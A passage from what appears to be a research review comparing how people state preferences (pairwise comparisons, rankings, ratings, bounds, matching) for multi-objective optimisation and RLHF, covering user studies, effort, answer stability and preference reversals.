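In *CRED* (2026), participants compared six pairs of robot movements for each task. In one task, the researchers told them that the robot should avoid passing over electronics. The true weights were −2 for each point of the path over electronics and −1 for each unit of path length, so avoiding one such point was worth two extra units of length. The instruction to avoid electronics does not by itself convey that exchange rate. The researchers found a few outliers in this task and suggest that some participants may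 not have followed the instructions.

The magazine briefs raise a similar problem. The general instructions told workers that high realism and high vividness were both desirable, but the brief for one of the history journals called for minimal colour. A worker who followed that brief would choose the less vivid of two equally realistic images, which violates the assumption that utility rises with every objective.

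Assigned preferences can also favour some query formats over others. A worker whose brief asks for high realism and little colour can turn it almost directly into bounds or weights, but has to apply it to each image to answer a comparison. Someone with only a vague feeling about what they want might find it easier to compare images than to choose numbers. A test with assigned preferences therefore can't show whether people can state bounds for their own choices.

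Participants who are given a persona also have little reason to change their minds, because the persona's utility function stays the same throughout the session. Someone looking for a real job may discover, after seeing the salaries on offer, that a long probation period matters less to them than they expected. These studies therefore leave out what people learn about their own preferences by choosing.

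### People using their own preferences

In a much larger study, *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) assigned 360 people to one of six interfaces. Half of them guided an AI system to summarise news articles briefly while preserving their meaning, and the other half adjusted the colours of photographs to their liking. Each interface had 30 users per task. People judged the summaries and photographs for themselves, without seeing value vectors or a Pareto front. They could stop after four rounds if satisfied, or continue for up to 20.

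For text summaries, average satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100 was 57 among people who rated one summary at a time, 64 among those who compared pairs and 74 among those who ranked several with ties allowed. The difference between pairs and rankings was significant in a direct test, but Ou and colleagues found no significant differences in satisfaction when they analysed pairwise comparison together with all the formats that showed several options. The averages are consistent with the popularity of ranking for job offers, but the evidence is not strong.

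In both tasks, people who rated one item at a time went through more rounds than those who compared pairs. For text, the number of rounds did not differ significantly between comparing pairs and ranking (p = 0.51). For photographs, people needed more rounds with pairs than with ranking in a direct test (p < 0.001), but the difference was not significant in the broader analysis.

Ou and colleagues recommend a hybrid format, in which people place several options in boxes labelled from "terrible" to "excellent", so that each answer gives both an order and a rough distance between options. They report that this format led to higher utility than all the others. Their figures support this for photographs, but for text their statistical table shows no significant difference in utility between the hybrid and the two plain ranking formats (p = 0.78 and 0.39).

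A more serious problem with this measure is that it depends on the query format. Nobody knew the participants' true utility, so Ou and colleagues used the ratings people gave or the utility that the system inferred from their rankings. A person may rate the same photograph higher on one interface than on another, and an inferred utility can rise because the model's uncertainty has fallen. The rating formats also used a different optimisation algorithm from the comparison formats, though the researchers ran simulations to check that the algorithms performed about equally well.

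Song, Gebhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation*, measured how much work people had left to do instead of relying on inferred utility. Twelve participants arranged virtual windows in a real room while wearing a headset. When a participant moved one window, the system identified which objectives the move had improved and prioritized them. If someone moved a music player next to their phone, for example, the system prioritized placing windows near related objects. It then searched for Pareto-optimal layouts with that priority and displayed the one closest to the participant's own arrangement.

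Song and colleagues compared this system with moving every window by hand, and with a version that picked the nearest Pareto-optimal layout without inferring priorities. Participants made significantly fewer adjustments with the system. They also tended to rate the overall experience higher, but that difference was not significant. Moving a window is closer to everyday behaviour than answering a query, and here it gave the system useful information about priorities. The study does not show how the same people would have done with comparisons or rankings.

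### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Long training times make user studies harder to run in reinforcement learning. In *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Zeng (2025) developed a method in which the user picks a favourite policy at intervals during training. The system then trains only policies that do at least nearly as well as the favourite on every objective. Zeng considered it impractical to have a person answer queries throughout a long run, and tested the method with three artificial users instead.

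Each artificial user had a linear utility function that weighted the two objectives 0.5/0.5, 0.7/0.3, or 0.3/0.7. In one task a car had to climb a hill quickly while using little fuel, and in the other a robot had to run fast with little effort. The method tended to reach a preferred policy faster than ordinary training when the user favoured one objective, but it sometimes got stuck at a local optimum.

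Zeng acknowledges that people learn during training and may change their minds, whereas an artificial user always picks the policy with the highest fixed score. The method lets users return to an older policy outside the current limits, but artificial users hardly test this feature because their preferences never change. They would also never choose a policy like the delivery robot's E, which is not best under any weight. The thesis therefore provides evidence about training speed but almost none about how people would cope with the questions.

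Researchers could avoid the long wait by training the policies first and asking people afterwards, as Zintgraf and colleagues did with the traffic settings. Zeng included a version that does this, again with artificial users.

Kompatscher and colleagues had people train agents, though towards a single goal. Ten experts used both an interface for comparing pairs and one for comparing groups. Most found the group interface more efficient and more useful, and seven complained about the information they got from the pairwise one. But they also found groups harder to work with, and one participant needed several rounds to get used to them. The expert with the highest score achieved it in a session with groups, but described pairwise comparison as quick and less demanding.

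### Small groups and researchers testing their own methods

With so few participants, only large differences can be detected. Both Amsterdam experts preferred ranking, but two people choosing at random would both pick it one time in four. In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025), eight of 12 participants with design experience preferred to guide a multi-objective system in ordinary language, and four preferred the alternative version. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 39% of the time. Here too, preference and experience differed, since participants generally felt more in control with the less popular version.

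The utility and trust ratings in the magazine study probably come from only about 12 people, since 11 of the 12 averages in the table above are values that 12 whole-number ratings could produce. Chen and colleagues let workers take part twice and used only the second session for these ratings, so that the novelty of the bounds format would matter less.

Larger studies are feasible. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) lists earlier decision analysis experiments with real participants. In one, 146 students and university staff compared coffee shops. Another involved 115 people who help choose the operators that run the Polkadot blockchain. These participants didn't need a persona because they already make this kind of decision.

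Most of these researchers were also testing formats they had designed themselves, and participants may notice this. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *“Yours is better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, conducted 450 interviews in Bangalore and found that people were about 2.5 times more likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it. The effect is probably weaker online, where nobody is watching. But Chen and colleagues' workers could easily guess which format was new, because three of the five questions in the entry quiz were about bounds.

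Researchers' design choices, such as the starting positions of the sliders in the magazine study, can also help their own format even if the researchers don't influence participants. Results that went against the researchers' expectations are therefore easier to trust. Zintgraf and colleagues proposed both ranking and clustering and expected people to like clustering best, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain why it came last.

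## Experiments on the time and mental effort each format takes

Most of the user studies above asked only a question or two about effort at the end of a session. Other experiments measured it more closely, but usually with short robot videos, photographs, legal documents or other material simpler than multi-objective policies. Their results differ on whether people judge one option faster than they compare two. Which is faster seems to depend mainly on how much people have to look at and how fine-grained their answer has to be.

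### How researchers measure effort

The simplest measure is answer time, from when the question appears to when the user answers. Designers can use it to work out how many questions fit into a session, but it doesn't distinguish a minute spent watching a video from a minute spent struggling with a decision.

Cognitive load is the share of a person's working memory that a task takes up. Researchers can't observe it directly, so some estimate it by adding a second, very simple task. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021), participants pressed a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. The more working memory the main question takes up, the longer people should take to press the key.

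Researchers can also ask people to rate their mental effort. Koppol and colleagues used a nine-point scale that the psychologist Fred Paas introduced in 1992. The NASA Task Load Index, a longer questionnaire, has separate ratings for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and success. Some researchers also ask people how confident they are in each answer, although low confidence may reflect a cautious person as well as a hard question.

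People who give up can also show how demanding a format is, but researchers usually remove them before the analysis. Koppol and colleagues recruited 150 people and kept 144 after discarding incomplete and duplicate sessions. Ou and colleagues collected data from 635 people for their study of six interfaces and kept 360. If a demanding format drives away the people who find it hardest, the average for those who stay will make the format look easier than it is.

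### Watching one landing or two

Half of Koppol and colleagues' participants judged videos of a simulated lunar lander trying to touch down upright between two flags. The other half judged one-word captions for photographs. Each person tried four ways of teaching the system, with five questions for each. Two of the four are query formats: giving one option a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and picking the better of two. They compared as follows:

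| Measure | Lunar lander | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer time | Longer for comparisons (p < 0.01) | No significant difference |
| Self-reported effort | Higher for comparisons (p < 0.006) | No significant difference |
| Reaction time on the second task | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Confidence in each answer | Lower for comparisons (p < 0.01) | Lower for comparisons (p < 0.01) |
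| Format people preferred | Comparisons | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down |

Comparisons in the lander task probably took more time and effort because people had to watch two videos instead of one. In the caption task, a comparison added only one word, and neither time nor effort differed significantly between formats.

The lower confidence appeared in both tasks, and extra material doesn't explain it. A comparison can force people to choose between two equally good or two equally bad options, while someone giving a thumbs-up only has to tell a success from a failure. Half of the lander videos showed successful landings and half showed failures, so if the researchers paired them at random, about half of the pairs contained two successes or two failures.

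Participants said that comparing landers took more mental effort, but they did not react significantly more slowly to the pink circle. Koppol and colleagues suggest this may be because the comparisons took longer to answer, which gave people more opportunities to respond to the circle. Some of these opportunities presumably came when people were only watching. Reaction time would then measure how busy people were at a typical moment, while their effort ratings may reflect the whole question.

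The caption task gives another reason to distrust reaction times. In this task, one of the other teaching methods, people marked the parts of a photograph that justified a caption. They took longest on this method and rated it the hardest of the four, yet they reacted to the circle fastest.

As a group, participants in the lander task preferred comparisons to thumbs-up answers, even though comparisons took longer, felt harder and left them less sure.

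### Ratings and comparisons per minute

Five questions per format are too few to show how people work over a longer session. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 20 people trained simulated robots for 30 minutes with each of two formats, in random order with a ten-minute break in between. They rated single clips as good or bad in one format and picked the better of two clips in the other. Each clip lasted one to two seconds.

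People gave 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, or 4.3 seconds per rating and 6.9 per comparison. Watching the second clip would explain one to two of the extra 2.6 seconds. Per clip, people were slightly faster when comparing, at 3.4 seconds. The gap varied between robots. With a simulated cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because many pairs of clips looked almost the same.

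Ratings could provide up to 14 bits a minute and comparisons up to 8.7, with two possible answers in each format. White and colleagues could measure performance for two of the robots, and for these, agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better.

Participants found comparisons more demanding and discouraging than ratings, and felt they had done the task better with ratings. White and colleagues report medians and quartiles for these answers but no significance tests. Participants still liked the two formats equally. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

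One of the researchers also tested scales with two to eight levels, training the cheetah three times with each. Agents did better with three to seven levels than with two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that when a scale has many levels, people can't easily attach a meaning to each one, so their ratings become less consistent.

Later researchers have built on the finding that ratings take less effort. Goldberger and Rudi cite it as a reason why their method for choosing the next question allows ratings and comparisons to require different amounts of effort. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents a new way to train agents from ratings and tests it with eight people, who gave 100 ratings in each of one or two robot tasks. Participants chose how many rating levels to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12.

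Participants' average workload on the NASA questionnaire was 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Kharyal and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that ratings are a practical format. But nobody made comparisons, so the score can't show that ratings are easier than comparisons. Participants also rated their own success at only 4.9 out of 7, so they found the task easy but were not sure they had done it well.

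### When comparing two is faster than rating one

Other experiments found the opposite. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, people took more than twice as long to rate one painting as to compare two. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference for long documents. Practising lawyers assessed AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, either by scoring an answer against a detailed list of criteria, which added points for good features and deducted them for faults, or by picking the better of two answers. Comparisons took less than half the time. They also recovered the intended order of quality much better, so the lawyers did not gain speed by being careless.

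The results probably conflict mostly because the studies asked for different kinds of single judgment. White and colleagues' participants only had to say "good" or "bad", while a lawyer with a list of criteria had to make many small decisions about one document. Someone choosing a number has to decide what each number means, and a comparison avoids that step.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports times for individual annotators. Their median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds for rating a painting on a five-point scale, but only from 21 to 28 seconds for comparing a pair. The fastest raters therefore spent less time on a painting than anyone spent on a pair, and the slowest spent far more. The interface's minimum times of 5 seconds per painting and 10 per pair may have affected these results. Practice may have too, because annotators did all their ratings before making comparisons.

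Answering on a finer scale can take longer even when people look at the same material. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), annotators who simply chose between two options took 45 seconds per pair, while those who answered on a five-point scale took 53. Each group had only five annotators, so one slow person could account for the difference.

### From two options to four

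Ou and colleagues provide the best evidence on how effort grows with the number of options. In their six interfaces, people rated one option with a slider, chose between two, rated several with sliders, ranked several without ties, ranked several with ties, or placed several in the labelled boxes of the hybrid format. Every interface also had an "I don't know" answer.

The table below compares the labelled boxes with choosing between two options. The figures are approximate and derived from the coefficients of Ou and colleagues' statistical models. The coefficients also imply that the boxes interface showed four options at a time.

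| | Two summaries | Four summaries | Two photographs | Four photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per screen | 40 | 67 | 7 | 22 |
| Seconds per option | 19 | 17 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Rounds before stopping | 7.0 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Minutes per article or photograph | 4.6 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

Ou and colleagues' table shows that longer lists significantly increased the time per option for photographs (p < 0.001) but not for summaries, although they conclude that longer lists do not increase it. Reading probably takes most of the time with summaries, and people have to read each one in any format. A photograph takes only a moment to look at, so comparing it with the others and moving it into a box make up more of the total. Sorting four options can take up to five comparisons, while a pair takes one.

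The way the system chose options may also have contributed. After the first four rounds, every screen included the best option so far, so participants already knew one of the two options in each pair but only one of the four in each list.

Lists still gave more information for the time people spent. A ranking of four items without ties provides at most 4.6 bits, and people took about as long to rank as to use the boxes. The upper limit for summaries is therefore about 4 bits a minute with rankings and 1.5 with pairs. For photographs, it is about 13 bits a minute with rankings and 8 with pairs.

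But people did not stop much sooner when they had lists. One reason may be that everyone had to complete four rounds, and people judging summaries completed only about seven, so better information could save them about three rounds at most. With lists, people also spent about 60% longer on each article and three times as long on each photograph, without being significantly more satisfied. Ou and colleagues recommend pairs when fast decisions matter most.

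Rating one option at a time took the most effort relative to what it achieved. People took longer to rate one photograph than to choose between two. With summaries, the time per screen did not differ significantly between the two formats, although a pair contained twice as much to judge. People who rated single options also went through more rounds.

### Ties and "I don't know"

Ou and colleagues also found that people ranking summaries answered "I don't know" about six times as often when ties were not allowed. Some of these people probably thought two summaries were equally good but had no way to say so. The difference matters for a utility model because a tie shows that two utilities are close, while "I don't know" may show nothing about them.

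People using the labelled boxes declared the most ties. Ou and colleagues see this as an advantage, but four options contain six pairs, so there are more opportunities for a tie. With summaries, people using the boxes declared about four times as many ties as people choosing between two options, which is less than the six times expected from the number of pairs. With photographs, they declared about 15 times as many, so the boxes do seem to have encouraged ties in that case.

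Ou and colleagues recommend the boxes largely because of utility scores that may not be comparable between formats, for the reasons given in the previous section. The system also used only the order of the options to choose what to show next, ignoring the distances and discarding ties and "I don't know" answers. The extra information therefore could not have improved the options people saw, though it might in a system that used it.

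The paper's reported results for summaries are also inconsistent. According to the text, boxes led to higher estimated utility than pairs, but in the table pairs have an advantage of 0.23 (p < 0.001). The plus sign in the table may be a misprint.

Ou and colleagues' exclusions could also have affected the comparison of times. They removed people who spent less than three seconds on a round of summaries or less than one second on a round of photographs, along with people who gave inconsistent personal details. A minimum time is more likely to remove honest answers from a quick format than from a slow one, so the true difference between pairs and lists may be larger. The researchers do not say how many people they excluded from each interface, so readers cannot tell whether some formats led more people to rush or give up.

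### Comparing groups of behaviours

In the expert study by Kompatscher and colleagues, ten participants with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning trained a one-legged robot to hop. They spent 21 minutes giving feedback on pairs of clips and 21 minutes using an interface that also let them compare groups. They produced 86.7% more preference pairs with the group interface, and nine of the ten experts produced more with it. Errors were slightly less common with the group interface, at 10.8% of pairs against 12.8%, but the researchers do not report a significance test for this difference.

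One decision about two groups could yield several pairs, so these figures don't mean that experts made decisions 86.7% faster. Experts may have made fewer decisions and thought longer about each, which would fit their complaint that groups were harder to work with. The group interface also displayed an overview of all the robot's behaviours and let people choose what to compare. Any of these features could have made the work more demanding or more productive.

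Agents trained with the group interface earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs. Seven of the ten experts got a better result with groups, but Kompatscher and colleagues say the sample is too small to claim a significant difference.

They also used the group interface themselves to teach three robots new movements. Two of the movements took 35 to 40 minutes and about 600 preference pairs each, or 15 to 17 pairs a minute. The third, a double backflip, took 34 minutes and 1,032 pairs, or 30 a minute. They cite an earlier project in which people taught a robot a backflip with 900 pairwise answers in less than an hour, or more than 15 a minute. Exploring the overview and assembling groups therefore used up much of the time that group comparisons saved, at least for the first two movements.

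### Fatigue in long sessions

Few experiments show whether people tire faster with one format than with another. White and colleagues had people work for 30 minutes with each format but left the effect of fatigue on consistency to future research.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in several batches. The average number of identical labels in a row rose from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, most clearly for two of the annotators. Agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the later batches, when those two also more often gave the same label five or more times in a row.

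The researchers interpret long runs of the same label as a sign that people were answering without thinking. A change in the texts could also lengthen the runs. If three labels are equally common and appear in random order, the average run is 1.5. If their shares change to 60%, 25% and 15%, the average rises to 1.8, even when the annotator considers every text carefully. The fall in agreement makes fatigue more plausible, but Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, can also fall when one label becomes more common.

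*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* is a rare study that compares fatigue between formats. Quality fell by 0.08 an hour when people made a plain choice, by 0.06 with a five-point scale and by 0.03 with the researchers' new format. People also answered fastest in the new format, at 38 seconds per pair. That speed is surprising, because the new format asks for a more detailed answer than a plain choice does, and the result may not hold up. Each group had five annotators, so the slower decline in quality with the new format could also reflect who happened to be in that group.

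The number of criteria shown at once also affects effort. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 people compared pairs of images of public spaces in five two-week batches, moving a separate slider for each criterion on the screen. The researchers found that displaying all six criteria at once tired people and made the interface harder to use, so they displayed three at random each time. This improved engagement, though part of the benefit may have come from leaving more room for the images.

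### What should carry over to value vectors

None of these experiments asked people to judge a policy from its value vector alone, so their results apply to that task only indirectly. Using value vectors should remove most of the extra time that a second video takes, because two or three numbers are quick to read.

Answers would take longer with more objectives. The Amsterdam traffic experts, who saw 11 numbers for each setting, averaged 8 to 11 seconds per pairwise answer. A ranking of four such settings would put 44 numbers on the screen. People had trouble with six criteria in *The urban right to AI*, which is a reason to keep lists short when there are many objectives, although they had to answer a question about each criterion instead of just reading a number.

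Thumbs-up ratings are less likely to stay easy when policies have several objectives. People can see whether a lunar lander has crashed, but a robot that scores 8 for speed and 5 for safety is neither a clear success nor a clear failure. To rate it, the user needs some idea of what else is possible. Ratings should still be quick when the user has firm limits, as a clinician does for the dose to the bladder.

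People may struggle to see any difference between two nearly identical clips. With value vectors the difference is plain, but it may still be hard to decide whether a small gain in speed is worth a small loss of safety. When two policies are almost equally good, a format without ties could again push people towards "I don't know".

The extra time that finer answers take should carry over better, because people spend it choosing the answer rather than looking at the options. Users in Chen and colleagues' study rated setting bounds as the most demanding format, and the researchers suggest that choosing exact values on a slider takes more thought than clicking a button or typing a rank.

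The time per option will probably rise with the length of the list, as it did for photographs, because small value vectors are also quick to take in. Keeping the list on the screen between questions would reduce this time, since the user would place only one new policy per question.

Fatigue from giving hundreds of labels should matter less when one person is choosing one policy. Neither Amsterdam expert spent more than about six minutes on any one format.

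## Whether people's answers are stable and agree across formats

A quick and easy question is of little use if the user would answer it differently tomorrow, or if another format would have led to a different policy. Researchers therefore measure test-retest reliability, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. They also check for transitivity, which means that someone who prefers B to C and C to A also prefers B to A, and for agreement across formats, which means that a person's comparisons, rankings and ratings all imply the same preference.

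### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients could differ in five features, including the years of life they would gain and their time on the waiting list. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled.

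The analysis covers the 52 participants who answered at least half of the questions. On three pairs with an obvious answer, they gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time. On three contested pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five people gave the same answer every time on each of the six pairs.

These percentages overstate how consistent people's answers are. Someone who chose by coin toss every time would still score about 59% over 20 repetitions, because one side usually comes out ahead. The reported averages and spreads imply that two answers by the same person to the same contested pair match about 80% of the time.

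The changes in people's answers look like the errors in a random utility model. When Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights, they found that people wavered more on contested pairs whose estimated utilities were close (r = 0.43). People also took longer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair), so haste is an unlikely explanation. The number of features that differed seemed to matter little, since one of the pairs with an obvious answer differed on all five.

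This is a problem for systems that choose informative questions, because those questions often compare options that the user values almost equally. The robot's designers could learn whether the weight on speed is below 0.625, close to the true 0.6, by asking the user to compare C with A, but the user answers correctly only 61 times in 100. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore advises designers to consider how much answers are likely to vary before relying on such methods.

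Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, compared with 89% for a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule. The researchers conclude that real participants changed how they decided between sessions. But the simulated participant never made a mistake, so a real person who kept the same weights but occasionally slipped would also fall short of 89%.

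Longer material may produce less stable answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI-written responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Their preference stayed the same in 17 of the 29 comparisons where it had been slight at first, and in 34 of the other 46. With so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. Some of the changes may also have been from a slight preference to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

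The same person's ratings can also change. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, and found 683 cases where the same person had scored two nearly identical items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases (20%). One person scored the same short chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The paper calls this a non-attitude, meaning that the person has no real opinion but has to enter a number anyway.

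None of these figures show which format is more stable, because the people, the material and the definition of "the same answer" all differ. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, but ratings chosen at random would be that close 52% of the time. A one-point change can also place one policy above another that the user had rated equally.

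A fair test would have the same people repeat both formats with the same options. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* came close. Each of its 15 experts judged 30 pairs of paintings and 10 single paintings a second time. The experts gave the same answer on 78% to 93% of the repeated pairs, but the paper reports no comparable figure for the ratings.

### Answers that form a cycle

If a user picks policy A over B, B over C and C over A, the answers form a cycle that no utility function can explain. The painting experts rarely contradicted themselves in this way, with between 0.1% and 4.5% of triples violating transitivity, depending on the expert. If people answered at random and could not declare ties, 25% of triples would be cycles.

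A person with a stable utility function can still produce an occasional cycle by making errors. With errors of the size assumed earlier, the robot's user would produce a cycle 18% of the time when comparing A, B and C in pairs, but only 4% of the time with B, C and D. The rate depends heavily on how close the options are, so cycle rates are hard to compare between studies that used different options.

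Transitivity is also no basis for comparing formats. A set of ratings can't contain a cycle, because numbers always have an order, and neither can a single ranking. Even someone who ranked the four policies at random would produce a transitive list. Pairwise comparisons can reveal a contradiction, but only if people compare enough pairs. A method that sorts policies by repeated halving, like that of Choi and colleagues, skips any pair whose order it has already inferred, so it would not detect a contradiction.

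### Choosing one option and pricing another

Random errors average out if the user answers enough questions, but a format can also push answers in one direction.

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) provides the classic evidence on whether answers agree across formats. In three experiments, 261 male undergraduates chose one bet from each of several pairs and later bid for each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a small prize, and the other a low chance of a large prize. The two bets had matching expected values (Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum, 1992). Students who chose the bet with the likely win often bid more for the other one.

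Lichtenstein and Slovic also transcribed an interview with one student who had done this repeatedly:

| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 11 in 36 | 35 in 36 |
| Prize | 1,600 points | 400 points |
| Loss otherwise | 150 points | 100 points |
| Times chosen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Bids | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |

Judged by either format alone, this student's preference was stable. But the choices favour B and the bids favour A.

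Suppose a designer treats the chance of winning and the size of the prize as two objectives and assumes linear utility with weight w on the chance of winning. The designer measures the prize as a share of 1,600 points and ignores the small losses. The utilities are then 1 − 0.69w for A and 0.25 + 0.72w for B, which are equal when w is 0.53. The choices imply that w is above 0.53, but the bids imply that it is below, at about 0.38 if bids are proportional to utility. No single weight fits both formats, and asking the student many more questions would probably not help.

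Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who bid start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. If they adjust too little, they bid too much for long shots. The psychologist Tversky later described a more general principle, called compatibility, that an attribute gets more weight when it matches the form of the answer. A bid is an amount of money, as is the prize, so the prize gets more weight. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, so inexperience does not seem to be the cause.

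### Choosing and matching

A related effect, called the prominence effect, appears even when nobody names a price. In a matching task, the user fills in a missing value so that two options become equally good. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic found in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (first published in 1988) that the more important attribute counts for more when people choose than when they match.

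*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended the finding to other formats. People were most likely to favour the option that was better on the main attribute when they chose between two options or judged how strongly they preferred one, less likely when they rated options, and least likely when they matched options or put a monetary value on them. A slider between two policies, like the one Wilde and colleagues used, may therefore have the same bias as a plain choice.

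The indifference adjustment in Burnat's *QUIVER* is a matching task. Burnat's simulated users had the same utility function when adjusting as when comparing, but real users may not. Suppose the robot's user matches policies as if the weight on speed were 0.6 but chooses between them as if it were 0.8. The designers would then pick B based on the adjustments and A based on the comparisons. A system that pooled the two kinds of answer would estimate a weight in between, which might not describe either kind.

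These experiments don't show which weight is the person's real one. Choosing resembles the final decision, since the person will end up with one policy, but someone who focuses on speed while choosing may later regret the loss of safety.

The set of options on the screen can also change the tradeoff a user expresses. Simonson and Tversky propose that people avoid extremes, so an option is more appealing in the middle of a set than at its edge. For the robot, B is the middle option among A, B and C, while C is the middle option among B, C and D. A user could rank B above C on the first screen and C above B on the second. The Plackett–Luce model does not allow for such shifts. Because a pair has no middle option, this problem affects pairwise comparisons less than rankings and clusters.

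### Ratings and rankings of the same AI answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared two formats on 500 pairs of answers written by a language model. One group of people scored each answer from 1 to 7. Another group saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments in each format and checked whether the answer with the higher score was also preferred in the direct comparison.

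The two formats gave the same verdict for only 40.6% of pairs, which Bansal and colleagues present as a serious inconsistency. In most of the disagreements, however, one format produced a tie and the other a winner (45.0% of pairs). The formats picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. When both picked a winner, they agreed about two times out of three.

Part of the disagreement must be between people, because 13 annotators did the ratings and 13 others did the comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* mistakenly cites the result as disagreement within the same annotators. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others. Agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point for pairs where only one side declared a tie. The same scoring gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons, so the two formats disagreed about as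 much as different people did within one format. Format may still have an effect, because the ratings and comparisons were each three-person verdicts, and two such verdicts should agree more often than one person's answer and a three-person verdict.

Bansal and colleagues' explanation is also unclear. According to their abstract, people rated denser answers higher but favoured accuracy in comparisons. In the example in the text, however, people preferred the denser answer in the comparison but gave it a lower rating.

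The format used to test a finished system can change how beneficial a training format appears. The researchers trained one scoring model on a language model's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each to pick the best of 64 candidate answers, and measured how often people preferred the picks to answers from a stronger model. When people judged by comparison, training on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and training on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for comparisons and 5.0 for ratings. A designer who both trains and tests with comparisons may therefore overestimate their benefit.

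*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* later removed the main weakness of this design by having the same experts rate and compare the same paintings. It mainly measured how well the experts agreed with each other in each format, so it does not show how often an expert's ratings contradicted their own comparisons.

### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit a preference model, instead of changing the model as designers usually do. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's judgments. Participants compared short routes in a delivery game where a vehicle lost one point per move, gained one per coin, and gained 50 for reaching its goal.

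In one model of preference, people add up the points earned during the clip. In another, they consider regret, which is how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. The models predict different preferences when, for example, a vehicle picks up coins while driving away from its goal.

Showing people either points or regret beside the clips moved their answers towards the corresponding model (p < 0.01), with about 40 people in each group. Teaching people to calculate the number also worked, with ten people in each group. Training in points carried over when people were tested in a different game, but training in regret did not.

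Changing only the wording of the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards the points model (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not move them significantly towards the regret model. In a version of the game with random events, a question written to favour a third model moved answers significantly towards the regret model instead. Designers therefore can't assume that a new wording will have the effect they intend.

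In most of the experiments, the system learned a better reward function from answers that fitted the assumed model more closely. The exception was the training in points, which improved the fit but led to poor learning. A close fit therefore does not guarantee good learning, even in a game where everyone knows the rules.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants the point values beforehand, so the researchers could check what the system learned against a known answer. Their methods changed how people turned those values into a choice. Whether such methods measure preferences better depends on whether the user's values stay fixed. A person choosing a real policy has no such list to consult and may form a preference while answering.

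The robot user who judges policies by their worse score would choose E. If the screen displayed a weighted sum beside each policy, this user might pick B or C because the sum was higher. The answers would then fit linear utility better, and the designers would lose the evidence that linear utility was wrong. Explaining the question, for instance by telling users to judge a year of deliveries rather than one trip, is easier to defend than showing the sum. A designer could test for undue influence by removing the display at the end and asking whether the user still prefers the chosen policy.

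### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

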